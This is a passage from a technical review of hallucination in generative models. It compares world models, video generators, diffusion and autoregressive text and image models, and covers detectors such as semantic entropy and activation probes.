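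The model has 350 million parameters and works in three stages. An encoder compresses each frame into a code. A dynamics model then predicts the next code from the earlier codes and the action. It uses a close relative of diffusion that turns noise into a code in a few steps. A decoder turns the predicted code into a frame. Feeding the predicted codes back into the dynamics model produces a longer generated video, called a rollout.

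Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for output that is "fluent and visually plausible, yet decoupled from reality". They trace one kind of hallucination to each part of this process. In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder reproduce a scene wrongly before the model has predicted anything. For example, given a maze it has never seen, the model may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data, so everything it then predicts takes place in the wrong maze.

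The second failure is in the dynamics model, which may ignore the action. The rollout then looks reasonable but would have looked much the same if the player had pushed the joystick the other way. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among different examples. If the prediction error rose by less than 10%, they counted the actions as ignored.

The third failure appears over many steps, when the rollout departs from what could physically happen. In Pong, for example, the ball may teleport back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang counted a rollout as diverging if it was no closer to the true video than a still copy of the last real frame.

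### Predicting the failures

Hansen and Wang propose three measurements that an engineer can take while the model runs, without knowing the true outcome:

- The round-trip residual is ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, where ẑ is the predicted code. It is large if decoding the code into a picture and encoding the picture again gives a different code, as should happen when the picture is unlike anything the encoder learned to handle.
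- Flow instability is the amount by which the model's estimate of the finished code still moves during the second half of the denoising steps.
- Inter-seed variance is the disagreement among several predictions that start from different noise but have the same past and the same action.

All three predictors rise in busy scenes, whether or not the model is wrong, so Hansen and Wang divided each by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next. They then compared the scaled predictors with rollout quality on about 9,000 sequences of 24 frames that the model had not trained on. Higher values went with worse rollouts, and the rank correlation had a magnitude of about 0.80 for each predictor.

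Part of this agreement may arise because they measured quality as improvement over a still copy of the last frame. In a scene where little moves, a still copy is hard to improve on, so the rollout scores badly. The predictor is also large in such a scene, because calculating it involves dividing by m, which is small. Low scores and large predictors would therefore occur together to some extent even if the predictors carried no information about the model's errors.

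Another of their results fits this suspicion. They tested how well each measurement separates tasks with a given failure from tasks without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For diverging rollouts, the three predictors scored between 0.92 and 0.94, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.93. For ignored actions, the predictors scored between 0.87 and 0.89 and motion scored 0.80, so there the predictors seem to measure something besides motion.

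### Changing the data

If thin coverage causes the failures, better coverage should reduce them. Hansen and Wang first tested this without collecting new data. Every training task had 260 recorded attempts, but an attempt lasted 25 steps in some robot tasks and 1,000 in Atari games. Sampling evenly across frames therefore showed the model 40 times as many frames from an Atari game as from one of those robot tasks. They continued the training, sampling evenly across tasks instead. All three predictors fell, and the rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of picture accuracy.

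The extra training steps could have produced some of this improvement, but probably not all of it. One version of the model used even sampling only for the encoder and decoder, while the dynamics model trained for the same number of extra steps on the old sample. That version's sensitivity to actions rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.29 when the dynamics model also used even sampling.

Hansen and Wang collected new data for the ten tasks they had held back. In a method they call curiosity, the world model predicts the results of several possible action sequences. The system then picks the sequence with the highest round-trip residual and runs it in the real simulator, which records the situations where the model seems most likely to fail. They compared 50 of these recordings per task with the same number from other sources. To get a task score between 0 and 1, they had a planning program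 choose actions using the world model.

| Source of the new data | Rollout quality compared with a still frame (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert programs | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Random actions, chosen without any model, scored 0.118. Hansen and Wang point out that curiosity achieved about 90% of the score from expert or human data. But the model already achieved 76% of that score without new data, so curiosity provided a little over half of the available gain. Each score is based on only three attempts per task.

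The rows for doing nothing and for random actions are the most surprising. Both kinds of data made the rollouts far more accurate but made the model less useful for planning than it had been with no new data. Hansen and Wang suggest that random actions don't guarantee broad coverage, and that planning depends on a narrow set of situations that random actions may seldom reach. That is plausible, but it means "coverage" has to refer to the situations that matter for a purpose, not just the amount of data from a task.

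### Whether thin coverage is the cause

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is "inherently a data coverage issue". Their evidence is strongest for perceptual failures. Their own encoder and decoder reproduced frames with an accuracy of about 17 decibels on the ten unseen tasks, compared with 38 on familiar ones. A ready-made encoder and decoder from the Wan video generator, trained on far more varied video, scored about 37 on both. Training their own encoder and decoder on fifty recordings per task, drawn from all sources combined, raised its accuracy on the unseen tasks to 38.

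The link is weaker for the other failures. The number of training frames for a task predicted ignored actions and diverging rollouts barely better than chance, at 0.60 and 0.53. Frame count is a crude measure of coverage, because a thousand frames of a robot standing still cover very little. Distance to the nearest neighbours in the training data measures coverage more directly, and it predicted these failures better, at 0.81 and 0.73. But it still did worse than the three predictors, and for diverging rollouts it did worse than motion alone.

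Kang and colleagues had earlier found that coverage strongly affected errors in a much simpler setting. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls that moved, fell and collided. For balls moving at a constant speed, they trained a model with 310 million parameters on three million videos. On new videos within the range of its training data, its average error in speed was 0.012. This was almost perfect, since measuring the speeds in the true videos already gave an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, and neither larger models nor more videos from the same range reduced it consistently.

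Kang and colleagues call the model's behaviour outside the range "case-based", because it imitates the nearest training case instead of applying a general rule. In one experiment, the training videos contained only slow and fast balls. When the first frames showed a medium speed, the model tended to slow the ball down or speed it up until it resembled a training example. With a narrower gap between slow and fast, the model mostly got the medium speeds right. In another experiment, the model learned from red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square straight after the opening frames in all 1,400 tests.

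This is almost the opposite of mode interpolation, in which an overly smooth score leaves an image between two clusters of real examples. Here a speed between slow and fast would have been correct, but the model moved to one of the clusters.

Training on more combinations of objects reduced the errors. In scenes that combined four out of eight kinds of object, people judged 67% of the videos of new combinations to be physically abnormal when the model had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, from 600,000 to six million, so variety was not the only change. But with the smaller set, people judged only 3% of the videos of familiar combinations to be abnormal, which suggests that the missing combinations were the main problem.

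A later study used the same simulator and changed the model instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, first reduce each frame to a few coordinates for the positions and extents of what it shows. From three frames they calculate a velocity and an acceleration, and then repeat three steps:

new acceleration = old acceleration + f

new velocity = old velocity + new acceleration

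new position = old position + new velocity

The network learns only f, the change in acceleration. For a ball moving at constant speed, f is zero at every speed, so the network doesn't have to learn anything new to handle speeds outside the training range. Averaged over five kinds of motion, its error in position rose from 0.044 inside the training range to 0.057 outside it. The error of an ordinary diffusion model with the same training range rose from 0.069 to 0.369. After training only on red balls moving from left to right, the new model correctly predicted the path of a blue square moving from right to left.

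Coverage alone does not explain these errors, because the same gap in the data caused large errors in one design and small ones in another. A gap therefore causes large errors only if the model cannot extend the pattern across it. The new design's drawback is that part of its physics was built in by hand. It also works only on simple shapes so far, and nobody has shown that a similar design could handle a crowd or a breaking wave.

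### Laws that models learn but do not always show

The swinging lamps tested a related question, whether a model can learn a law that hardly affects its training videos. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. If θ is the largest angle, in radians, and T₀ is the period of a very small swing, the period is

T = T₀ · (1 + θ²/16 + …),

which makes a 60° swing about 7% slower than a 10° one. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the lamps' squared displacement in training. Five of the six generators that Li, Wang and colleagues tested nevertheless reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a real swing. Their training contained no equation for the pendulum. It only rewarded accurate video.

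The same models could fail badly when the task started differently. HunyuanVideo left a lamp hanging motionless in the air when given a single frame of it held out at 60°, but continued the swing correctly when given two seconds of a real swing that ended in the same position. It had evidently learned how the lamp moves, but could not infer from one frame that the lamp was about to fall. Of the six models, only Wan could do so, and only in three of four runs.

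This error may well come from a gap in coverage too. The lamps were at rest when the training videos began, so an opening frame with a lamp at 60° was probably unfamiliar. But the gap would then be in interpreting the first frame rather than in the law of motion, and more videos of pendulums in motion might not fix it.

The coverage explanation is harder to apply to falling objects, because many videos show things falling. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) found that objects in generated videos fall too slowly, and that two identical balls dropped from different heights do not accelerate equally. Additional training on 100 examples corrected both errors in one model. A hundred examples add very little to the falling objects already in a large generator's training data, so they more likely changed how the model used what it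 had learned.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for such unused knowledge inside three video generators. They took pairs of possible and impossible videos, such as one in which an object vanishes behind a screen, and ran the generation process backwards from each video to noise. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the impossible videos from the network's internal activity. For the best model, the classifier was right 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Classification based on the compressed videos that the network received as input was no better than chance, so the signal arose inside the network.

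This resembles the finding of Ferrando and colleagues that a language model can invent facts about a name even when its internal activity marks that name as unknown. In both cases, the model contains information that could prevent an error but doesn't always do so. However, Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational, and a classifier can find a pattern that the generator never uses.

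### From simulated tasks to general video generators

Hansen and Wang say that their findings may not extend to models with billions of parameters or to recordings from real robots. Their world model also differs in kind from a system like Sora. In a simulator, the past and the action usually determine what happens next, so a prediction is right or wrong. Many different videos would correctly match a prompt such as "a dog runs along a beach", so differing from one of them is not in itself an error.

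In a generator that receives only a text prompt, the closest error to an ignored action is a mismatch with the prompt. But a prompt, unlike an action, can give away the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, the model may have captured the physics or may just have followed a prompt that mentioned falling. Every caption in the PhyRubric test states the outcome, so passing does not show that the model could have predicted it.

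Coverage is also much harder to define for general video. Hansen and Wang could plot where a robot's hand had been during training and see that the errors clustered near the edges, but nobody can draw such a map for all the videos on the internet. Chen, Kang and colleagues found that most models did worst on the visible effects of heat and sound, and conjecture that this is because reflections and shadows are more common in training data. They also mention that melting is gradual and sound shows only indirectly, either of which could make a scene hard to generate however many examples there were.

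### Thin coverage and rare facts

Thin coverage in a video model's training data seems to be the equivalent of a birthday that appears only once in a language model's training text. In both cases, the model has to produce something specific from few or no relevant examples, and its output resembles its training data. Someone who knows what the data contains can therefore predict some of the errors before seeing the output.

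Errors in video most resemble those in text when the missing content is arbitrary. If a player opens a door in a game level that isn't in the model's training data, no amount of training on other levels can determine what is in the room. The model will probably show a typical room, just as a language model that lacks a person's birthday gives a typical date. Only a recording from that room would help, and a system that seeks out such recordings is much like one that looks up the birthday.

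Motion is different because it has a pattern to learn. The models that Kang and colleagues trained were almost perfect on new cases within the training range because they could generalize from examples at similar speeds. Kalai and colleagues' singleton rate, applied to speeds, would wrongly predict errors on almost every new case. Speed varies continuously, so hardly any two balls move at exactly the same speed, and nearly every training example would count as a singleton.

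Training on more combinations of objects made videos of unseen combinations much better. A better design can also make up for missing examples of motion, as it did in the model that calculates velocities. Neither remedy helps with a stranger's birthday, because a model can't work it out from other people's birthdays, however many are in its training data.

The imaginary walls in Hansen and Wang's maze are hard to classify, but they are more like a wrong name in a summary than a fabricated birthday. A maze's layout is as arbitrary as a birthday, but the picture given to the model showed the layout, just as the article being summarized contains the right name. Wan's ready-made encoder handled the unseen tasks well without special training on them, so the ability to reproduce an unfamiliar scene seems to transfer.

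Carriages stay rigid in almost every video of a train, so a shortage of examples is a poor explanation for the bending carriage in the Glenfinnan clip. The model may have copied a real pattern at the wrong scale, since a whole train bends as it goes round a curve, although each carriage stays straight. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this against Sora's training data.

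## Separating the effect of the medium from the effect of the method

Either the medium or the method could explain why a chatbot's false dissertation title is believable while an image generator's six-fingered hand is visibly wrong.

Let e(medium, method) be how often one kind of error occurs. The gap between an ordinary image generator and an ordinary chatbot then splits into two parts:

e(image, diffusion) − e(text, autoregressive) = [e(text, diffusion) − e(text, autoregressive)] + [e(image, diffusion) − e(text, diffusion)]

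The difference between a chatbot and a diffusion image generator combines the effect of changing the method for text with the effect of then changing the medium while keeping diffusion. Comparing the two systems gives only the total, so separating the effects requires testing at least one less common combination of medium and method, such as a text diffusion model.

| | Autoregressive generation | Diffusion |
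|---|---|---|
| Text | Most chatbots, including those built on LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 | LLaDA, Dream |
| Images | Janus-Pro, Emu3.5 | Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 |

Diffusion works somewhat differently in the two rows. An image generator removes noise from continuous values, while LLaDA and Dream fill in masked tokens. The simplest form of mode interpolation cannot occur in these language models, because no token is halfway between "May" and "June" the way a pixel can be halfway between two shades. These models can show the effect of generating text out of order, but not the effect of an overly smooth score function.

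Some systems also belong in two cells. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a network that predicts text token by token and makes images with a close relative of diffusion, so comparing its sentences with its pictures would again change both the medium and the method.

### Text made by diffusion

LLaDA and Dream start an answer as a row of blanks. At each step, the network predicts a token for every blank, using the words on both sides, and the system keeps the predictions that seem most certain. This context could in theory help a model avoid mistakes, but neither model can change a token once it has filled a blank, so an early mistake stays and influences later predictions.

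Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, paired each of two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with an autoregressive model. LLaDA-8B was paired with Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar design and size. Dream-7B was paired with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Its training started from Qwen's trained weights, so the two should have much the same factual knowledge. All four are base models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 5,000 factual questions from Wikipedia pages and graded the answers. Guo and Tan also asked the models about 2,000 made-up species and medicines.

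| | LLaMA-3-8B (autoregressive) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | 85.94% | 95.13% | 89.06% | 92.54% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 10.30% | 3.92% | 9.06% | 6.04% |
| Refusals, as a share of all questions | 28.72% | 21.40% | 18.12% | 26.96% |
| Made-up names treated as real | 73.35% | 87.10% | 94.05% | 98.50% |

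The first row, which Guo and Tan call the hallucination rate, is higher for diffusion in both pairs, but the difference is small compared with the rates themselves. The models are small and the questions are hard, and with both methods most of the answers they gave were fabricated. This is what we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' statistical account, which does not depend on the method. The ranking also depends on the denominator. As a share of all 5,000 questions, Dream gave fewer wrong answers than Qwen2.5 (about 67% against 73%) because it refused more often.

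Differences in knowledge may explain part of the remaining gap. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) suggests two reasons why diffusion language models learn less from the same amount of computation. They are trained to fill in blanks in many different orders, and they get a training signal only from the blanked-out tokens, whereas an autoregressive model learns from every token in a fixed order. A model that has learned fewer facts will fabricate more, whether it is a diffusion or an autoregressive model. LLaDA got fewer than half as many answers right as LLaMA-3, which fits this explanation. The Dream pair controls for knowledge better, but turning Qwen2.5 into a diffusion model took further training, and Guo and Tan acknowledge that this could have changed its knowledge.

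The results were mixed among models with chat training. LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model that started from the weights of the autoregressive Ling-mini-2.0, gave wrong answers at almost the same rate as Ling-mini (89.89% against 90.58%), but it accepted only 39.25% of the made-up names, while Ling-mini accepted 80.20%. Guo and Tan found that LLaDA2.0-mini had learned a few stock refusals, one of which accounted for 564 of its 1,215 refusals. They could not tell whether it was better at recognizing unfamiliar names or just more likely to refuse.

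The clearest difference was in the form of the errors. Guo and Tan annotated 200 faulty outputs from the two diffusion base models and found three kinds of error, sometimes more than one in the same output.

| Breakdown | What happens | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The answer stops abruptly, often because separately written parts do not join up | 18% | 13% |
| Incomplete denoising | The answer dissolves into repeated fragments or empty symbols | 60% | 44% |
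| Context intrusion | The answer switches to an unrelated topic, often mathematics or code | 38% | 58% |

In one case of context intrusion, Dream or LLaDA gave a common name for the mushroom *Suillus salmonicolor* and then explained how to find the area of a triangle. Guo and Tan think this happens when the model fills a later blank with a common token, such as a number, and then has to write text that leads up to it. Dream had more intrusions than LLaDA, and it fills blanks in a more scattered order, while LLaDA mostly works from left to right.

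The percentages cover only faulty outputs, so they do not show how often an answer breaks down. Guo and Tan also did not annotate the autoregressive models in the same way, and small autoregressive models can get stuck repeating themselves too. The diffusion models had to fill as many as 1,024 blanks at once, more than their training prepared them for. Even so, incomplete denoising is the closest thing in text to an artifact. Its rarity in ordinary chatbots may therefore come partly from how they generate text, as well as from their size and training.

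### One model, two orders of writing

Models that describe photographs allow a cleaner test, because some of them can write in either way without retraining. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) had six diffusion models and four autoregressive ones describe 500 photographs. They measured the share of mentioned objects that were not in the photograph, and used GPT-4o-mini to check the descriptions for language errors such as repetition and bad grammar. They then made two of the diffusion models fill in their blanks one at a time, from left to right.

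| Model and way of writing | Mentioned objects that were absent | Descriptions with language errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dimple, usual diffusion | 19.59% | 13.8% |
| Dimple, left to right | 16.23% | 2.0% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, usual diffusion | 18.43% | 3.0% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, left to right | 17.50% | 1.2% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, diffusion in half the steps | 18.87% | 87.6% |

(The language figures leave out descriptions whose only fault was that they were cut off at the length limit, which happened mostly to autoregressive models.)

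The last row shows the contrast best. LaViDa-LLaDA normally takes 128 steps to fill 128 blanks. With half the steps, it had to fill about two blanks per step. This ruined its language but hardly affected which objects it mentioned.

When a model fills two blanks in the same step, it chooses each word independently of the other. Suppose it is completing "She flew to ___ ___" and gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" equal probability. If it draws both words at once, each at random, half of the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". A model that writes in order can base the second word on the first. The mismatched names resemble local generation bias in images, where each part looks right but the parts don't fit together. Mentioning a clock that isn't in the photograph is a different kind of mistake, because "a clock on the wall" is a coherent phrase whatever order the model writes it in.

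Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that the order of writing determines fluency but leaves hallucination largely unchanged. That is a little too strong for Dimple, since writing in order cut its mentions of absent objects by about a sixth. This closed two thirds of the gap between Dimple and LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model with the same training data and a rate of 14.50%. Dimple may be unusually well suited to writing in order because it had autoregressive training before its diffusion training.

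Other differences between models matter more than whether they use diffusion or autoregression. Of the ten models, Dream-VL, a diffusion model, had the lowest rate of absent objects in its descriptions, at 11.69%, slightly below the autoregressive InternVL2.5 at 12.63%. The highest rate was 19.75% among the diffusion models and 26.62% among the autoregressive ones. Dream-VL wrote fairly short descriptions, which leave less room for mistakes, but the model with the shortest descriptions had the 19.75% rate.

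Both diffusion and autoregressive models preferred longer answers in multiple-choice questions, but the bias was much stronger in most of the diffusion models. On questions about similar-looking birds, LaViDa-LLaDA chose correctly 97.7% of the time when the right option was longer than the others and 6.4% when it was shorter. When the right option was shorter, the model's final answer matched the one it had favoured at the first step 97.3% of the time, so the later steps almost never corrected it. Diffusion does not make the bias inevitable, since LLaDA-V, another diffusion model, still answered 47% of the questions with short correct options correctly.

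### Images made token by token

Autoregressive image generators and some video generators predict codebook entries. A visual tokenizer converts pictures into these entries and back, so an error can come from the prediction or from the tokenizer's decoder.

On CVTG-2K, a test with two to five pieces of text in each picture, lettering results vary more within each method than between methods.

| System | How it makes images | Words right |
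|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 7B | Autoregression | 1.7% |
| LongCat-Next | Discrete tokens | 76.4% |
| Emu3.5 | Autoregression | 91.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Diffusion | 49.7% |
| Qwen-Image | Diffusion | 82.9% |

The figure for LongCat-Next comes from *LongCat-Next* (2026), and those for Emu3.5, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image come from *Emu3.5* (2025). Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report Janus-Pro's result in *Residual Decoder Adapter*. They attribute much of the bad lettering in autoregressive models to the tokenizer, and tested this by adding a second decoder that restores fine detail, without changing the generator. In a version of Janus-Pro that had already been specially trained on text, the second decoder raised accuracy on one set of pictures from 24.52% to 58.26%. The generator had evidently predicted many usable tokens that the original decoder blurred.

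In the ordinary Janus-Pro 7B, the same addition raised accuracy on another lettering test only from 8.85% to 10.07%. A better decoder cannot restore spelling that the generator did not produce. This failure also shows that garbled lettering can occur without diffusion, even though an autoregressive generator can use every earlier patch when it predicts the next.

*Beyond Words* (March 2025) called tokenization a fundamental bottleneck for lettering because lettering remained poor even with large amounts of training data. Emu3.5 overcame this bottleneck within months. Its developers trained the tokenizer partly on images rich in text, and later rewarded the generator for text that a text-recognition program could read. Emu3.5 can also pass its tokens to a diffusion decoder. Its success shows that next-token prediction is compatible with excellent lettering, but not that next-token prediction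 caused the improvement.

Differences between languages point more directly to training. *Emu3.5* reports that FLUX.1-dev scored 0.607 out of 1 for English and 0.005 for Chinese on a test of rendering long passages. Qwen-Image scored 0.943 and 0.946, so a diffusion model can render Chinese text well. FLUX.1-dev uses the same method for both languages, so the method alone cannot explain its gap. The most likely explanation is that its training data contained too little Chinese, either in the images or in the text used to train it to interpret prompts.

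Counting comes closest to a controlled comparison. In *Know, then Draw*, Mao, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained several generators of about 400 million parameters on the same number of images. One first learned to predict image tokens autoregressively, then to turn those tokens into pixels by diffusion. It drew the right number of objects for 40% of the counting prompts, while the three that used only diffusion scored between 27.5% and 33.75%. The spacing of the scores suggests that each is based on 80 pictures, in which case the lead over the best diffusion-only model is five pictures.

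The choice of tokenizer mattered more. The autoregressive method scored 65.5 on GenEval, a broader test of whether objects, numbers, colours and positions match the prompt, when its tokens described what a picture contains. It scored 54.7 when the tokens were designed to reproduce the picture's details. Plain pixel diffusion scored 61.2, so whether the autoregressive method beat it depended on the tokenizer.

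Language backbones also complicate such comparisons. *Visual-CoG* (2025) says that autoregressive models consistently interpret prompts better than diffusion models. But autoregressive image generators are often also language models, which could explain their advantage. Qwen-Image is a diffusion model that uses a language model to process prompts, and Mao, Ge and colleagues list its GenEval score as 0.87 out of 1. Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model, scores 0.80. Training data also affects the score. In *ShareGPT-4o-Image* (2025), training Janus-Pro on new images raised its GenEval score by 0.04.

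*MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested anatomy by giving each generator 300 prompts for pictures of people. The score is the percentage of pictures that showed the requested people and had no anatomical fault detected by an automatic judge. FLUX.1-dev scored 46, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3 scored 27, and Janus-Pro scored 22. GPT-image-1, which OpenAI has described as autoregressive, scored 45. The judge missed more than a third of the anatomical faults that people had marked in other pictures, so the true scores are probably lower.

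Wang and colleagues suggest that "unified" models, which both interpret and generate images, may have an advantage. Comparing them with other models does not isolate the effect of autoregression, because some unified models, such as Bagel, generate images with a method related to diffusion. The generators also produce different kinds of pictures. Wang and colleagues think FLUX.1-dev does well partly because it tends to produce common, stable poses, while Seedream 3.0's more varied pictures create more opportunities for mistakes.

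Targeted training improves both kinds of generator. Li, Shi and colleagues, whose work on judging anatomy was discussed earlier, trained diffusion models on paired images of correct and faulty bodies, which substantially reduced anatomical errors on new prompts. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ordinary rewards did not reduce the artifacts in Janus-Pro's pictures, but adding a reward aimed at artifacts made the pictures more realistic.

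### Content, method and training data

There is good evidence that fabrication in text depends more on the content than on the generation method. When a model lacks a fact, it tends to supply a plausible falsehood whether it writes in order or fills in blanks, and the method changes the rate only modestly. The evidence for images is indirect, because none of these experiments gave autoregressive and diffusion generators the same training and then asked them to draw the same arbitrary facts, such as the number of tracks at Glenfinnan.

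The method most clearly affects whether the parts of an output fit together. Making one model fill two blanks at a time ruined its sentences, even though its knowledge and training data did not change. But the method cannot fully explain artifacts, because Janus-Pro draws malformed people and illegible signs without diffusion. Its tokenizer accounts for some of these errors, and its size and training may account for more.

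Training data affects every kind of error in these comparisons, which makes it the hardest factor to separate from the others. Developers who change the method usually change the data too, and a newer model tends to be larger and to have a better language backbone. A ranking of finished products is therefore weak evidence about the effects of autoregression or diffusion themselves.

Emu3.5 may offer a way to separate the two effects for images. After training it as an autoregressive model, its developers adapted it to fill in all the tokens of a picture over several rounds of denoising, which is a form of diffusion. They report that this made generation faster without reducing quality. But the mix of errors could change even if overall quality doesn't, so it would be more informative to count wrong fingers, letters and objects in pictures from both versions.

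### An experiment to separate them

A full test would teach the same facts and rules in both media by both methods. The facts could be randomly chosen birthdays for 10,000 invented people. The text version would give each name and date in a sentence, and the image version would show the name above a calendar of 365 squares with the birthday shaded. The rule could be the one Lu and colleagues used, that a row of parentheses must contain an even number of each kind, because such a row can be typed or drawn.

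Four models of the same size, one for each cell of the table, would learn from the same examples. Both image models would use the same visual tokens, so they would differ only in method. A fifth model, using diffusion on pixels, would test for the effects of an overly smooth score. Some birthdays would appear 100 times in training, some once and some never. The researchers would also hold back some valid rows of parentheses.

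Nearly all guesses about the unseen birthdays would be wrong in every cell, so the useful comparison would be the form of the error. A model that neatly shades one wrong square has fabricated a date, while two half-shaded squares are an artifact. If only the diffusion models half-shaded two squares, the method would be responsible. If both token-based image models also did this, and neither text model produced anything comparable, such as two dates run together, the medium or its tokenizer would be the likelier cause. Comparing the birthdays seen once with those seen 100 times would show how much repetition helps in each cell. The parentheses would show whether a model that states facts cleanly can still break a rule.

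The hardest part would be making the comparison fair. Diffusion language models seem to learn more slowly, so they could learn fewer facts from the same amount of training. The researchers would need to compare the models twice, once after the same number of training examples and once when each model had reached the same accuracy on the birthdays that appeared 100 times in its training data. A difference that disappeared in the second comparison would come from how fast the models learn, while one that remained would be better evidence that the method itself produces the error.

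## Testing whether the same warning signs and remedies apply

Engineers can often detect or reduce an error without knowing what caused it. They have developed detectors and remedies for text, images and video mostly separately, though some look alike. If the same measurement detects both a made-up birthday and a six-fingered hand, the two errors may be related, but how strong this evidence is depends on why the measurement works.

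### Asking a language model again

A simple way to check a chatbot is to ask it the same question several times. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) says that one early detector, SelfCheckGPT, is based on the premise that a model tends to repeat statements with a factual basis, while its fabrications vary from one answer to the next. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday fit this pattern.

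Correct answers vary too, because there are many ways to word them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings instead of words. The system samples several answers, and a language model puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In the simple version set out in *HalluScan* (2026), it is

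H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

where p_k is the share of the answers that fall in group k.

Suppose a chatbot gives a person's birthday as "3 July", "July 3rd", "15 June", "It was 15 June" and "1 January". The answers form three groups by meaning, with shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the entropy H is about 1.05. H would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if they were five different dates. A measure that compared exact words would give 1.61 here, but it would give the same value for five differently worded versions of the correct date.

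Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. In one case, a LLaMA 2 model gave a different function for the protein STARD10 each time, and semantic entropy correctly flagged the answer. In another, about the launch of a television service, semantic entropy raised a false alarm because it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, it had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

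Semantic entropy did worse in a more recent comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 detectors on 17 data sets with newer models. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over eight sets of questions.

| Detector | What it uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
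| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| SAPLMA | Internal activity during one answer | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

Part of the drop may come from using five answers instead of ten, and part from the different models and questions. No detector was best on every task. SAPLMA scored between 60 and 73 on code, and semantic entropy was close to chance on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B.

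SAPLMA is an activation probe, a small classifier that learns to recognize wrong answers from a model's internal activity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token as the model writes it. For token i, the score is

p_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

where h_i is the model's internal activity at that token, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To train the probes, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or not. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a probe of this kind had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy reached 0.71. The labels were imperfect: in a test with planted errors, the labelling system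 found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the details that nobody had changed.

Probes may depend too heavily on their training examples. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity did worse when the new questions came from a different source. In OpenHalDet, the probes were trained on part of each data set and tested on another part of the same set, which probably inflated their scores. However, the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on names, dates and similar details also detected wrong answers in mathematics.

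### Watching an image settle

Two runs of an image generator should differ anyway, so Aithal and colleagues looked for disagreement within a single run, among the model's successive estimates of the finished picture. In the experiments with clusters of numbers, the estimate settled during the last 20 or so steps for good samples but kept moving for samples that ended up between clusters. Their trajectory-variance filter measures this movement as

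Hal(x) = average of (x̂_t − x̄)² over a chosen range of steps

where x̂_t is the estimate at step t and x̄ is the mean of the estimates over that range. The filter discards samples with a high value.

| Data | Faulty samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Clusters on a grid | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

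Aithal and colleagues report that the filter removes over 95% of hallucinations in the synthetic tests while keeping 96% of good samples. It is clearly less accurate on hands. They labelled about 130 generated hands, 40 of which had missing or extra fingers. At the rates in the table, the filter would keep roughly 79 pictures, and 8 of these, about one in ten, would still show missing or extra fingers.

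Other researchers have had less success with it. When Triaridis and colleagues discarded the 10% of their generated hand images with the highest variance, the number of faulty hands fell by about 9%. Discarding 10% of the images at random would lower the number about as much, unless they replaced the discarded images with new ones.

### Counting the ways an image can change

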